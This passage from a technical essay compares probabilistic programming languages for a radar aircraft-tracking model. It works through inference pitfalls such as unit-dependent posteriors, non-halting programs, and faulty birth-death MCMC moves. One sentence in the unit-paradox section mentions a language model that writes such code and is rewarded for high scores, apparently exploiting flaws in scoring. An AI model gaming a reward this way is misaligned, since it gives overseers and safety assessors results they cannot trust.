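There are always ten slots for aircraft, and each slot has a random switch that determines whether it holds a real aircraft. The slots are numbered 0 to 9, so a blip whose source is 10 is a false alarm. Fixed sizes like this are common in Pyro. Its tutorial *Gaussian Mixture Model*, on sorting data points into clusters, sets the number of clusters at two.

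Setting a maximum number of aircraft changes the model. A Poisson distribution with a mean of five gives a 6.8% chance of nine or more aircraft. With ten slots, each filled half the time, the chance is 1.1%, and more than ten aircraft are impossible. With 100 slots and the same mean, the chance is 6.3%, which is close to the original, but the computation is larger. If an eleventh aircraft appeared, the ten-slot system would have to explain its blips as false alarms or assign them to other aircraft, which is worse than raising an error because nobody would notice.

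`poutine.mask` makes the program ignore the positions of empty slots. It is one of several masking options in Pyro, which confuse some users. *Request for more masking tutorials* (2023), a Pyro GitHub issue, asks how the options differ in practice, including how masking should differ between a model and its guide.

In *Understanding 1D Tracking Tutorial*, a thread on Pyro's forum, a newcomer with long experience of tracking reports that the tracking tutorial's program worked for 1 to 5 and 8 to 11 time frames but failed for 6, for 7, and for every number tried from 12 to 48. The user traced the failure to a probability that the program computes as the expected number of objects divided by the number of blips in the frame. This value is greater than one when there are fewer blips than the expected number of objects. With our radar's numbers, a sweep has fewer than five blips 44% of the time,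 so the same line would fail on almost half of all sweeps, precisely when the radar had missed something. Pyro did check the value and stop, but only while the program was running, so whether the error appeared depended on the data.

#### What the separate probabilities leave out

Pyro has a module that matches detections to objects. It takes a score for the existence of each potential object and a score for each pairing of an object with a detection. The module includes an exact method, which goes through every combination and is useful only for testing, and a fast approximation called loopy belief propagation. The approximation repeatedly passes numerical messages between objects and detections about which pairings are plausible.

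Both methods return a separate probability of existence for each object. A small case shows the effect. Suppose there is room for two aircraft, each with prior odds of 1 to 10, and two sweeps show one blip each. Suppose also that each blip fits either aircraft ten times as well as it fits a false alarm. The relative weights are then

- no aircraft: 1
- one aircraft, in a given slot: 0.1 × (1 + 10)² = 12.1
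- two aircraft: 0.1² × (1 + 10 + 10)² = 4.41

Since the single aircraft can be in either slot, the total is 1 + 2 × 12.1 + 4.41 = 29.61. Each aircraft exists with probability (12.1 + 4.41)/29.61, or 56%. Belief propagation settles at 58%, which is a good approximation. The distribution of the number of aircraft is much less accurate if one treats the two probabilities as independent:

| Number of aircraft | True posterior | From separate exact probabilities | From belief propagation |
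|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| 1 | 81.7% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.1% | 33.4% |

The true posterior gives a 3% chance that the sky is empty, while treating the separate probabilities as independent gives almost 20%. Almost all of this error comes from reporting a separate probability for each aircraft slot, and hardly any from belief propagation. If the two blips come from one aircraft, it occupies one slot and the other is probably empty, but two independent probabilities cannot represent that dependence. An assessor whose safety rule depends on the number of aircraft should ask for the joint distribution.

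Pyro's strengths are that it can use the same hardware and libraries as deep learning and has ready-made parts for standard problems. Its *Kalman Filter*, for example, follows a single object in two dimensions over 100 time steps, with an exact formula for the gap between predicted and measured position. Pyro also has an exact method for small matching problems, which engineers can use to test the fast method.

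### Neural networks inside the model

According to Pyro's tutorial on models, the basic unit of a program can be any Python object that one can call like a function, including a PyTorch neural network. This is valid Pyro code:

```python
def radar(screen, net):
    z = pyro.sample("z", dist.Normal(torch.zeros(64), 1.).to_event(1))
    pyro.sample("screen",
                dist.Bernoulli(logits=net(z)).to_event(1), obs=screen)
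```

The Pyro program draws 64 random numbers, and a network turns them into a picture of the radar screen. With a screen of 10,000 pixels and one hidden layer of 512 units, the network has 5,163,280 weights. The BLOG model has eight numerical assumptions, each of which a radar engineer could explain. Nothing in the Pyro program corresponds to an aircraft, so a user cannot query the number of aircraft. It is still a probabilistic program, with a prior, evidence and a posterior over the 64 numbers.

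**Transparency therefore depends on the individual program rather than the language.** The other languages don't guarantee it either. A Gen model can call a neural network, and BLOG's Java distributions can contain anything. An assessor learns very little from the label "probabilistic program" without seeing the code.

Many models fall between the two extremes. Pyro's tutorial *Attend Infer Repeat* reproduces a model that builds an image by adding one object at a time. The number of objects is uncertain, and a neural network draws each one. The code shows that the image consists of separate objects with positions, but not what the network can draw. The tutorial calls inference in this model "particularly tricky" because the number of steps is a discrete choice, and inference needs a special technique to keep the training signal from becoming too noisy.

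For the radar, a network could sensibly supply the chance of detection, which depends on distance, weather and aircraft type in ways that are hard to write down. Its output would have a definite meaning, so engineers could compare it with measured detection rates. The network could not add aircraft or change their positions. A mistake in its output could still matter a great deal, even though the surrounding program would be as readable as before. If the true chance of detection is 0.9 and the network returns 0.99 in heavy rain, the computed chance that the radar has missed at least one aircraft falls from 39% to 5%.

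A network may also appear only in the guide. The model's assumptions then stay readable, and the network affects how well the system computes their consequences.

### Gen: named choices and inference written by the user

Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at MIT published Gen in 2019 as an extension of the programming language Julia. In Gen, the radar model for one sweep could be:

```julia
@gen function sweep()
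    n ~ poisson(5)
    x = [({:aircraft => i => :x} ~ uniform(0, 100)) for i in 1:n]
    screen ~ blip_set(x, 0.9, 1.0, 0.5)
end
```

The number of aircraft has no upper limit. Gen gives each random choice a name, called an address. For example, the position of the second aircraft is at `:aircraft => 2 => :x`. If a program uses the same address twice in one run, Gen stops with an error. This rules out one version of the mistake that `mem` prevents in Church, where two separate draws are treated as one property.

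The function `blip_set` does not come with the language. The engineer has to write it, because the radar returns an unlabelled set of blips and Gen attaches evidence to named choices. It needs one piece of code that draws a random screen and another that computes the probability density of a given screen:

p(blips | aircraft) = e^(−0.5) × Σ over matchings of [ Π 0.9·N(z; x, 1) × Π 0.1 × Π 0.005 ].

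The sum covers every way of matching some blips to some aircraft, with at most one blip per aircraft. In each term, the first product is for the matched pairs (N is the normal density of a measured position z around a true position x), the second is for the aircraft that the radar missed, and the third is for the false alarms, which occur at a rate of 0.005 per kilometre. Five aircraft and five blips allow 1,546 matchings, and ten of each allow 234,662,231, so a real system needs a shortcut. The model's four readable lines depend on two pieces of code that are harder to read. A reviewer also has to check that both pieces describe the same distribution, since Gen does not enforce this.

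#### Looking at single traces

In Gen, a trace is an object that other code can inspect and change. An engineer can look up `trace[:n]`, read the position of a particular aircraft, replace one value and compute how much the probability changes. An assessor can therefore test a hypothesis directly, for example that the radar has missed a sixth aircraft.

The result needs careful reading. Take a trace with five aircraft and add a sixth, far from every blip. The Poisson distribution contributes a factor of 5/6, the position a density of 1/100, and the missed detection 1/10. The new trace scores only 1/1200 as much as the old one, which makes an unseen aircraft look like a negligible risk. But that aircraft could be anywhere along 100 km, and it could have any of the six numbers. Altogether,

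100 × 6 × 1/1200 = 0.5,

so one unseen aircraft is half as probable as none, in agreement with the earlier calculation. A score belongs to one fully specified trace, whereas safety questions are about large groups of them.

#### Writing the inference program

Gen also lets users write the inference procedure themselves, in the same language as the model. The code below tries moving an aircraft by a kilometre or two:

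```julia
@gen function nudge(trace, i)
    {:aircraft => i => :x} ~
        normal(trace[:aircraft => i => :x], 2)
end

trace, accepted = mh(trace, nudge, (3,))
```

The function `mh` works out whether to accept the move to the new trace, so the engineer does not have to derive a formula that is easy to get wrong. But using `mh` does not make the procedure adequate. `nudge` never changes the number of aircraft, so a system with no other kind of move would always report its initial guess for that number.

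Gen's *Object Tracking with Sequential Monte Carlo* introduces a method that suits radar better than importance sampling or Markov chain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling generates many complete guesses independently and weights them. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one complete guess and keeps revising it. Sequential Monte Carlo carries a population of guesses forward in time. At each sweep, the program extends every guess, gives more weight to those that predicted the new blips well, and replaces bad guesses with copies of good ones. It can therefore give the operator an updated answer after each sweep without starting again from the first.

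Custom inference makes Gen faster than a generic engine, because an engineer can propose new aircraft near unexplained blips instead of all over the corridor. The assessor then has to review the inference program as well as the model, but the two are clearly separated, so changes to `nudge` don't change the model.

### Maintenance, users and a choice

BLOG is the most readable of the four languages but probably the riskiest to depend on. The reference for version 0.9 dates from 2014, and there is little public sign of maintenance since, so an engineer who uses its engine today should expect to fix bugs alone. Church is in a similar position and now matters mainly for its influence. Goodman, one of its creators, later helped create Pyro.

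Pyro has far more users. Its GitHub repository has about 8,200 stars and 980 forks, a rough measure of interest, and a larger community is more likely to run into faults and report them, as happened in the forum thread. The newest listed release, 1.9.1, dates from 2024, so development may have slowed. The tracking module is in the section for contributed code, and its copyright notice covers 2017 to 2019. A popular language can contain parts that few people use, so an assessor should check the age of the relevant parts.

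Gen comes from ProbComp, the MIT group that was still arguing for probabilistic programs in June 2026. A newer version, GenJAX, runs on JAX, a Google library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors. Compiled JAX code uses arrays whose sizes are fixed in advance, so anyone who moves the radar model to GenJAX for speed will probably have to set a maximum number of aircraft, as in Pyro.

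For a system that has to pass an assessment, BLOG may be most useful as a specification. The radar specialist and the assessor can debate its seven statements without touching the code that will run. For the running system, Gen is the better choice if the number of aircraft must have no upper limit, and Pyro if a high maximum is acceptable and there is a lot of data. The engineer then has to show that the translation is faithful to the BLOG model. A first test is to give the translated program a single sweep with five blips, ignoring their positions. It should reproduce the earlier posterior, in which five aircraft have a probability of 46%. A ten-slot Pyro model would fail this test because the number of slots switched on does not follow a Poisson distribution.

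## Checking that a program defines a probability distribution

The 46% test compares a translated program's posterior with the original's, so it assumes that both programs have one. For BLOG, a theorem proves this for a large class of models. The other languages accept more programs but provide weaker guarantees.

### BLOG's guarantee

According to Russell, every well-formed BLOG model defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. A model is *well-formed* if no value depends on itself, even indirectly, and if no chain of causes goes back forever.

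Breaking either condition can leave a model with many distributions or with none. If A and B copy each other, any probability of "true" between 0 and 1 is consistent with the model. If A copies B but B takes the opposite value to A, no world is consistent with the model. Endless chains fail in the same two ways. A switch that always keeps yesterday's setting, with no first day, could be on with any probability. If an aircraft's position drifts by a random amount at every sweep, with no first sweep, the position has no distribution, because its spread would have to be larger than any number.

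The radar model is well-formed. `Leaves` depends on `InFlight`, and `InFlight` depends on `Leaves` at the previous sweep. The sweeps start at `@0`, so every chain of dependencies ends. A tool can confirm this by looking at the time arguments, but one that compared only the names would find a cycle and reject the model.

In a harder case from Milch, a hurricane will strike two cities, A and B, in an unknown order. The damage to each city depends on its preparations, and the second city's preparations depend on the damage to the first. So A's preparations may depend on the damage to B, and B's on the damage to A. The model is still sound, because only one city is hit first and so no single world contains both dependencies. To verify this, a checker has to track the conditions under which each dependency applies. *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* attaches such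 a condition to every dependency and shows when a network with cycles still defines a unique distribution.

Russell credits Milch's doctoral thesis with the full definitions and notes that the two conditions are undecidable in general, but that some sufficient conditions on a model's text are easy to check. To see why no check can work for every model, suppose X depends on Y, and Y depends on X if and only if some simulated program halts. The model then has a cycle exactly when that program halts, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

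Milch proved his results only for models without real numbers, so his theorem did not cover the positions in a radar model, although his engine accepted such models. In 2018, *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* covered models with real numbers by proving that a BLOG model defines exactly one distribution if its network of dependencies has no infinite backward chain, which also rules out cycles. The newer theorem doesn't seem to use the conditions under which dependencies apply, so a hurricane model with real-valued wind speeds may need its own proof.

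The rules are also stricter than necessary. According to *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* (2012), the conditions for contingent networks exclude even simple chains that run backwards without end, though some of these have exactly one distribution. If the switch changes its setting each day with probability 0.1, the distant past stops mattering, and the switch must be on today with probability 1/2. The exclusion matters little to an engineer, because a model with a first day and a starting probability of 1/2 gives the same answers. *Bayesian Logic Programs* has a comparable condition for a different language. Loosening the rules can create a more serious problem, since *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* cites a result by Jaeger that queries become undecidable if a variable may have infinitely many ancestors.

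### Programs that may never stop

Church, Pyro and Gen define a distribution through the runs of a program, and a run has to end before it has a result. Suppose each object creates two more with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. In Church, this function counts the objects:

```
(define (count-objects)
  (if (flip 0.6)
      (+ 1 (count-objects) (count-objects))
      1))
```

Let h be the probability that a call halts. It halts if the object creates nothing, or if it creates two others and both of their calls halt, so

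h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. The probabilities that a run finishes within one, two, three and four generations are 0.4, 0.496, 0.548 and 0.580. This sequence rises towards 0.667 without passing it, so the smaller solution is the right one. The other third of the probability belongs to runs that never end, so the probabilities of the program's results add up to only two thirds.

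An engineer would probably set a time limit and discard the unfinished runs, which changes the model. The program produces a single object with probability 0.4, but the probability among finished runs is 0.4/0.667 = 0.6. If the time limit is long, the finished runs look just like those of a program in which each object creates two more with probability 0.4, instead of the 0.6 the engineer wrote.

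BLOG allows worlds with infinitely many objects, so for the same process it assigns the missing third of the probability to those worlds, and the total is one. Under Milch's rules, a query for the number of objects has the value `null` in an infinite world.

No probability is missing as long as the chance of creating two objects is at most 0.5, because the process then halts with probability 1. At 0.49, a run creates 50 objects on average. At 0.5, the process still halts with probability 1, but the average is infinite. At 0.51, about 4% of the probability is missing. If the system learns this chance from data, retraining could raise it above 0.5 without any change to the code.

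For arbitrary programs, halting with probability 1 is harder to decide than ordinary halting, as the computer scientists Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen proved in 2015. If an ordinary program halts, running it will confirm this. With a random program, a longer analysis only raises the lower bound on the halting probability h, and no finite analysis of this kind can show that h is exactly 1. Even a hypothetical machine that could solve the Halting Problem would not be enough, because it could check whether h exceeds 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 but would have to make infinitely many such checks. Deciding whether the average running time is finite for every input is harder still.

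People can still prove termination for particular programs. In *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty*, Ye, Woodcock and Foster (2023) estimate the meaning of a loop with two sequences, one rising from 0 and the other falling from 1. If the two meet, the loop has only one possible meaning. For the spawning process, the first would stop at 0.667 and the second would stay at 1, and the gap between them is the missing third. Ye and colleagues verified their theory and six examples, two of them with loops, in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person still has to propose the loop's distribution before Isabelle can check it, and they leave continuous distributions to future work.

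### Adding probabilities to densities

A program that always halts can still give a meaningless answer when conditioned on evidence. A continuous measurement has probability zero of taking any exact value, so engines use a probability density instead, such as 0.4 per metre. A density becomes a probability only when multiplied by a width.

*Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* shows how an inference engine can reach a wrong answer by treating probabilities and densities as the same kind of number. A student is equally likely to come from the United States, where grades run from 0 to 4, or from India, where they run from 0 to 10. In each country, 1% of students have exactly the top grade, and the other grades are uniformly distributed. If a student's grade is exactly 4.0, the student must be American, because an American student has a 1% probability of getting exactly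 that grade and an Indian student has zero probability. But standard importance sampling gives "American" a weight of 0.01, a probability, and "Indian" a weight of 0.99/10 = 0.099, a density, so it reports a 91% chance that the student is Indian.

The paper fixes this with *lexicographic likelihood weighting*, which stores the number of densities that went into each weight alongside the weight itself. The American explanation has a count of zero and the Indian one a count of one. The algorithm keeps only the samples with the lowest count, because a density times a vanishing width is negligible next to a probability. The paper proves that the estimates converge to the right answer.

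Any sensor with a limit can cause the same error. In another of the paper's experiments, six radars measure their distance from an aircraft, and a radar almost always reports exactly its maximum range when the aircraft is beyond it. Suppose the measurement error is 0.1 km and no reading can exceed the maximum. A maximum reading then has a density of about 8 per kilometre if the aircraft is right at the edge of the range, and a probability of 0.999 if it is out of range. An ordinary engine favours the larger number and puts the aircraft at the edge, although the reading shows that it is out of range. In the experiment, the ordinary method settled on the wrong positions, and the lexicographic version found the right ones.

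*Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) reports that four tools, including BLOG and an exact method in Pyro, now solve the grade example correctly. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) adds a related method to a logic programming language. However, *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) reports that the general problem remains. Gen, Pyro and two popular statistical systems, Stan and PyMC, still build their posteriors by multiplying whatever numbers the observations supply. Saad also explains that a line-by-line check would miss the error because the right weight for an observation in one branch depends on which values the same variable can take in all the other branches.

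### Answers that change with the units

Suppose two worlds have equal prior probability. One contains an object whose measured position has a density of 0.4 per metre, and the other contains no object and no measurement. An engine that multiplies densities gives them weights of 0.4 and 1, so the first world's posterior probability is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. Changing the unit to centimetres reduces the density to 0.004 and the posterior probability to 0.004/1.004, or about 0.004.

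Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, ran a program of this kind in the language Anglican. The program draws a person's height from a distribution around 1.7 metres and then, with probability 1/2, takes account of a measurement of 2.0 metres. The average height was about 1.81 metres. When Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, the average was about 170 centimetres.

Open-universe models are especially exposed to this, because different worlds contain different numbers of objects to measure. The BLOG radar model avoids the problem. Every world has to explain the same five blips, each as an aircraft or as a false alarm, so every weight contains five position densities and a change of units cancels out. The trouble starts with a shortcut that seems natural in Pyro or Gen:

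```
if aircraft_exists:
    observe(measured_position)
```

Here, the program has no likelihood term for the measurement in worlds without the aircraft. Giving those worlds a false-alarm density, say 0.01 per kilometre, fixes this. The posterior probability that the aircraft exists is then above 99.99%, whatever unit of length is used.

The score of a single Gen trace depends on the units, even in a sound model. With positions in kilometres, the trace with a sixth, unseen aircraft scored 1/1200 as much as the original. In metres, it would score 1/1,200,000 as much. Integrating the score over all positions of that aircraft gives the same total in either unit.

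Counting the measurements in each branch doesn't catch every error. If one branch measures a person's height and the other measures weight, the engine adds densities per metre to densities per kilogram. Lexicographic weighting doesn't help because both branches contain one density. Jacobs also gives an example without branches, which conditions on two sounds being equally loud. One version of the program compares the sounds in decibels and the other compares their energies. Calculated by hand, the average energies from the two versions differ by a factor of about 270,000. They differ because "equal to within a small tolerance" means different things on the two scales, and a fixed tolerance in energy favours quiet sounds.

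Jacobs does not consider these paradoxes an insurmountable problem, since programmers can avoid writing such programs. That is reasonable for careful people, but less reassuring when a language model writes the code, as in Karwowski and colleagues' experiment, and is rewarded for high scores.

### What an exact observation should mean

Jacobs fixes this by making the programmer state a width for every exact observation, in the units of the measurement, and then letting all the widths shrink toward zero together. The engine calculates with infinitesimal numbers of the form rεⁿ. When it adds two with different powers of ε, it keeps only the one with the lower power, because the other is negligible. The answers no longer depend on the units. In the two-world example, the weights are 0.4ε and 1, so the world with the object gets a posterior probability of zero.

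This answer is consistent, but probably the opposite of what the programmer wanted. If a measurement has arrived, the world where nothing could have produced one should be the one with a posterior of zero. The program omits the fact that a measurement arrived, and no rule for handling densities can supply it.

Saad's more basic objection is that the numbers Jacobs's limits produce do not form a distribution. Let E be the event that a reading is exactly 2.0, and consider shrinking intervals around 2.0. The limit gives E probability zero, because E has probability zero conditional on each interval. But it gives each interval probability one. The intervals share only the point 2.0, so in a distribution E would also have probability one. Saad finds that the limits still work when the evidence is the value of one fixed function of the trace.

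Saad builds an alternative on such functions. It defines a family of posteriors, one for each possible reading, whose average over all readings is the prior. Mathematicians call this *disintegration*. For example, a program draws X from a normal distribution centered at zero and then observes that X² = 4. By symmetry, X should be 2 or −2 with equal probability. The density rule gives every run a weight of zero, and Saad reports that some systems fail silently here. Disintegration gives the right answer, and Saad derives a version of Bayes' rule that extends it to programs with loops, branches and mixed variables. The work dates from October 2026 and is purely mathematical, so no engine uses the rule yet.

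For a posterior to exist, the total weight of all worlds must also be finite and above zero. In another of Saad's examples, the program draws a variance that can be arbitrarily close to zero, then observes a reading of exactly 0 from a normal distribution around 0. The density of that reading has no upper limit, and the total weight is infinite. An importance sampler would still print an average. The radar model can't fail this way, because its measurement error has a fixed standard deviation of 1 km, so no blip from an aircraft can have a density above 0.4 per kilometre.

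### Posteriors that no algorithm can compute

Some posteriors are well defined but cannot be computed. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two random numbers whose joint distribution a computer can calculate to any accuracy. The distribution of the first given the second encodes the Halting Problem, so no general inference algorithm can exist, however slow.

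*Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) has a simpler example. It starts with a rising sequence of fractions a₁, a₂, … that a computer can list, although their limit α is not computable. One can build such a sequence by numbering all programs and adding 2⁻ᵏ when program k halts. The computer can keep adding terms, but it cannot calculate how much remains to be added.

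We now pick a random point in a square so that, if it lies about 2⁻ⁿ from the left edge, its height is uniform between aₙ and 1. A computer needs only finitely many of the fractions aₙ to calculate the probability of any region to a given accuracy. But on the left edge, the height is uniform between α and 1, and no computer can calculate its density, 1/(1 − α).

Measurement noise removes the obstacle in many practical cases. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the conditional distribution becomes computable when the measurement has independent, computable noise with a sufficiently smooth and bounded density. The radar's Gaussian position error meets these conditions. Saad criticises systems that force users to add artificial noise to an exact observation, because this changes the model, but a real instrument's error belongs in the model anyway.

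### What a tool can check today

| Question | What a tool can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does a value depend on itself or on an endless chain? | Accept models whose names form no loop, or whose time steps count back to a fixed start | Prove that conditions rule out the cycle, as in the hurricane model |
| Does the program halt with probability 1? | Settle it for loops of fixed length and simple spawning; check a finished proof | Find the proof for other loops and recursion |
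| Does a variable mix point probabilities with densities? | Weigh the two correctly, in the extended version of BLOG | Look for sensor limits and other special values in other languages |
| Does every world explain the same measurements? | Stop with an error if two runs reach different observations | Add the missing explanations, such as false alarms |
| Do the weights have a finite total above zero? | Confirm a finite total if every density has an upper limit and the number of observations is fixed | Prove it in other cases, and show that some world fits the evidence |

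An assessor can quickly test a program, without any theory, by running it in metres and again in centimetres with the same random seed and comparing the answers. This would have exposed the fault in the height program, but passing the test does not prove that a program is sound.

An engineer can also restrict the program so that the automatic checks are enough, by keeping observations out of random branches, avoiding unlimited recursion, and including realistic noise in every continuous reading. The single-sweep radar model in Gen meets these restrictions, even though it sets no maximum number of aircraft.

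## Computing answers and checking that they are correct

A program that defines a distribution has one correct answer to each query, but for most open-universe models the inference engine can only approximate it. Ordinary software tests compare an output with the correct one, which is unknown here, and a faulty engine produces probabilities that look as plausible as correct ones.

### A random walk that creates and deletes aircraft

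Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the most general approximate method. It takes a random walk among the worlds that fit the evidence:

1. Start in any such world s.
2. Draw a changed world s′ from the proposal distribution q(s′ | s).
3. Move to s′ with probability α, and otherwise stay in s.
4. Note whether the query is true in the current world, then return to step 2.

The share of steps in which the query is true is the estimate of its posterior probability. The usual rule for step 3, called Metropolis–Hastings, is

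α = min(1, [p(s′) × q(s | s′)] / [p(s) × q(s′ | s)]).

The p factors favour probable worlds, and the q factors correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Because p appears in the rule only as the ratio of p(s′) to p(s), the engine never has to compute the total probability of the evidence, which is usually the hard part.

In a closed universe, every move changes a property of a known object, but an open universe also needs moves that create and delete objects. For example, with the usual rates and everything else held fixed, the number of aircraft that the radar has missed follows a Poisson distribution with mean r = 0.5, and each could be anywhere in the 100 km corridor. At every step, a coin toss selects either a birth, which adds a missed aircraft at a random position, or a death, which removes one of the missed aircraft at random. If a death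 is selected when there are none to remove, the walk stays where it is.

Suppose there are n missed aircraft and the toss selects a birth. Ignoring the numbering of the aircraft, three factors enter the ratio:

- The new world has r/100 times the probability density of the old one, per kilometre of the new aircraft's position.
- The birth chose that position with a density of 1/100 per kilometre.
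- The reverse move would have to pick this aircraft out of n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

The coin toss has the same probability in both directions and cancels. So

α = min(1, (r/100) × (1/(n + 1)) / (1/100)) = min(1, r/(n + 1)).

For a death from n aircraft, the same reasoning gives an acceptance probability of min(1, n/r). With r = 0.5, the walk accepts every death, and it accepts half of the births when there are no missed aircraft, a quarter when there is one and a sixth when there are two.

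It is easy to forget that the death has to choose among n + 1 aircraft. Without the factor 1/(n + 1), the walk accepts births with probability min(1, r), and its long-run frequencies are proportional to rⁿ instead of rⁿ/n!. For r = 0.5, the results are:

| Missed aircraft | Correct walk | Without the factor 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 50% |
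| Chance of three or more | 1.4% | 12.5% |

Nothing in the faulty output looks wrong at this rate, but the fault is obvious when r is one or more, because the walk then has no stable long-run distribution. At r = 2, the number of aircraft grows without limit, by about one every four steps.

### Partial worlds and BLOG's guarantee

The BLOG radar model can give an aircraft a position at every future sweep, so a complete world may contain infinitely many values, which no computer could store. BLOG's engine therefore moves between *partial worlds*, each of which fixes some of the values and represents all the complete worlds that agree with them. Russell explains that the engine keeps only the values on which the evidence or the query depends, directly or indirectly. It omits positions after the last observed sweep unless the query depends on them.

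Milch and Russell prove that the walk's estimate converges to the exact posterior under three conditions:

- Every complete world that fits the evidence belongs to exactly one partial world. If two partial worlds overlapped, the walk would count the shared worlds twice.
- Each partial world settles the query, which is then true in all of its complete worlds or in none.
- The walk is *ergodic*, meaning that it can get from any partial world to any other and does not visit them in a fixed cycle, and its long-run frequencies are proportional to the partial worlds' probabilities.

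According to Russell, BLOG's algorithm converges to the correct answer for any well-formed model, provided the walk is ergodic. Whether the walk is ergodic depends on its moves. For example, in a simplified test model with perfect detection and no false echoes, two aircraft and the two blips they produced can be paired in two ways. If each move reassigns only one blip, switching pairings would require first assigning both blips to one aircraft in the same sweep, which is impossible. The walk therefore stays in its first pairing forever, even though every acceptance probability is correct. A move that swaps both blips at once solves the problem.

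The guarantee also does not cover how long convergence takes. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012) attributes much of the slowness to BLOG's default engine, which uses only a variable's causes when drawing a new value for it. For an aircraft's initial position, the engine draws a random point in the corridor, regardless of the radar data. Only about 2% of such points are within 1 km of a given blip. Gibbs sampling also uses the variable's effects, in this case the blip, and the paper reports substantial speedups on several models.

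Engineers can replace BLOG's default proposal with their own Java class. The engine then computes only the p part of the acceptance ratio, and the class has to return the q part. An engineer could easily leave a factor of 1/(n + 1) out of the q part.

Milch and Russell remove some of this burden by letting the proposal use unnumbered objects. If a world contains n publications and a partial world describes m of them, there are n!/(n − m)! ways to number the m, and the engine multiplies the probability by this factor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 publications have been cited. A move that splits one cited publication into two raises the number cited to 201 and multiplies the factor by 800, because any of the 800 uncited publications could be the new one.

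This works only if something in the partial world identifies each object, such as "the publication that citation 1 refers to". Otherwise the numbered versions overlap, and the factor counts some worlds more than once. The shortcut therefore fails for missed aircraft, which matter most to a safety assessor, because they have no blip to identify them. Milch and Russell write that the proposal has to use numbered objects in such cases.

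They tested the engine on four sets of 295 to 514 citations, where the task is to group the citations that refer to the same publication. They compared it with a hand-written Java program for almost the same model. On one set, BLOG recovered 95.6% of the true groups exactly and the Java program 95.1%, and the differences on the other sets were also small. BLOG took about five times as long (70 seconds against 14 on the first set). Agreement between two separate implementations is useful evidence that neither has a serious bug, though the same people wrote both. For both programs on all four sets, the last of the 10,000 steps was more accurate than the average step, so the early part of each run lowered the averages. On one set, BLOG's average was 78% and its final figure 82%.

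### Letting Gen do the algebra

Gen takes over both halves of the formula. In the method that Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka (2020) present in *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming*, the engineer writes three short programs. The first is the model p. The second, q, makes the random choices that a move needs, such as the position of a new aircraft. The third is a function f that turns the current trace x and the move's choices y into a new trace x′ and the choices y′ that would undo the move. Gen then computes

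α = min(1, [p(x′) × q(y′ | x′)] / [p(x) × q(y | x)] × |J|),

where |J| measures how much f stretches the continuous values. To split one cluster of data points with mean μ into two, for instance, a move may draw a number u and use the means μ − u and μ + u. This doubles areas in the plane of possible values, so |J| = 2. Gen finds this factor by automatic differentiation, the technique that neural network libraries use for training.

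The 1/(n + 1) can no longer be left out in the same way, because a death move randomly draws the index of the aircraft to delete, and Gen takes the probability of that choice from the line of code that makes it.

A different mistake is still possible. The function f must be its own inverse, so applying it twice must give back the original trace and choices. In an example from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a death can delete any object in a numbered list, but a birth always adds the new object at the end. If the death removes the second of five objects, the reverse birth puts it back in fifth place. For the missed aircraft, this code would accept births with probability r/(n + 1)² and report a mean of 0.41 instead of 0.5.

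Gen can test for this. It draws a random trace and a random move, applies f twice and compares the result with the original. Two further checks confirm that the new trace is possible under the model, and that f reads as many continuous values as it writes. These checks can also run during inference, where Gen rejects any move that fails one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues prove that the walk still has the right long-run distribution with these rejections. With the faulty birth move, only deletions of the last aircraft would pass the check, so the walk would be slower, but the mean would return to 0.5.

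They also say that the checks are incomplete. A random test can miss a fault that occurs only in rare traces. The `nudge` move, which shifts aircraft but never changes their number, passes all three checks even when it is the only move in the system.

Several projects extend this approach to open universes. *GenWorldModels*, by George Matheos and colleagues including Russell, adds to Gen a BLOG-like modelling language and a second language for writing the moves, and implements the resulting algorithms automatically. An engineer would then have BLOG's number statements and Gen's algebra in one system. But its developers describe it as unreleased research software. It has no user documentation and runs only on a modified copy of Gen, so it is a poor basis for a system that has to pass an assessment. *Nonparametric Involutive Markov Chain Monte Carlo* gives a general procedure for moving between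 traces of different sizes and a proof that the sampler is correct.

In sequential Monte Carlo, it is difficult to compute the weight of each guess after an update. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023) automates this calculation with a pair of programs. The forward program updates a guess using the new blips, perhaps by adding an aircraft near an unexplained one. The backward program proposes what the guess may have been before the update. The system computes the weight from these two programs, so nobody has to derive it by hand. The backward program need not be exact, but a poor one makes the weights vary more, so the engine needs more guesses for the same accuracy.

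The engineer can still make ordinary programming mistakes. The introductory example in probcomp's *GenSMCP3.jl* (2023), the software package for SMCP3, contains one. Its forward program should record the old value from `previous_trace`, the guess it receives, but it reads `trace`, a name the same document gives to an unrelated simulation. Anyone who ran the snippets in order could get wrong weights without an error message.

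### Guides that miss part of the world

Variational inference fits a distribution, called a guide, to the posterior instead of moving from one possible world to another. The guide must have the same *support* as the model, meaning the set of worlds that the model allows. A mismatch in either direction causes problems, but only one kind is easy to notice.

If the guide can produce a world that has zero probability under the model, log p is minus infinity for that world. This makes the ELBO, the quantity that training is meant to increase, minus infinity too. For example, the model might draw a standard deviation between 0 and 10 while the guide draws it from a normal distribution, which can produce −1. Training may still seem to work for a long time if the guide rarely draws such values.

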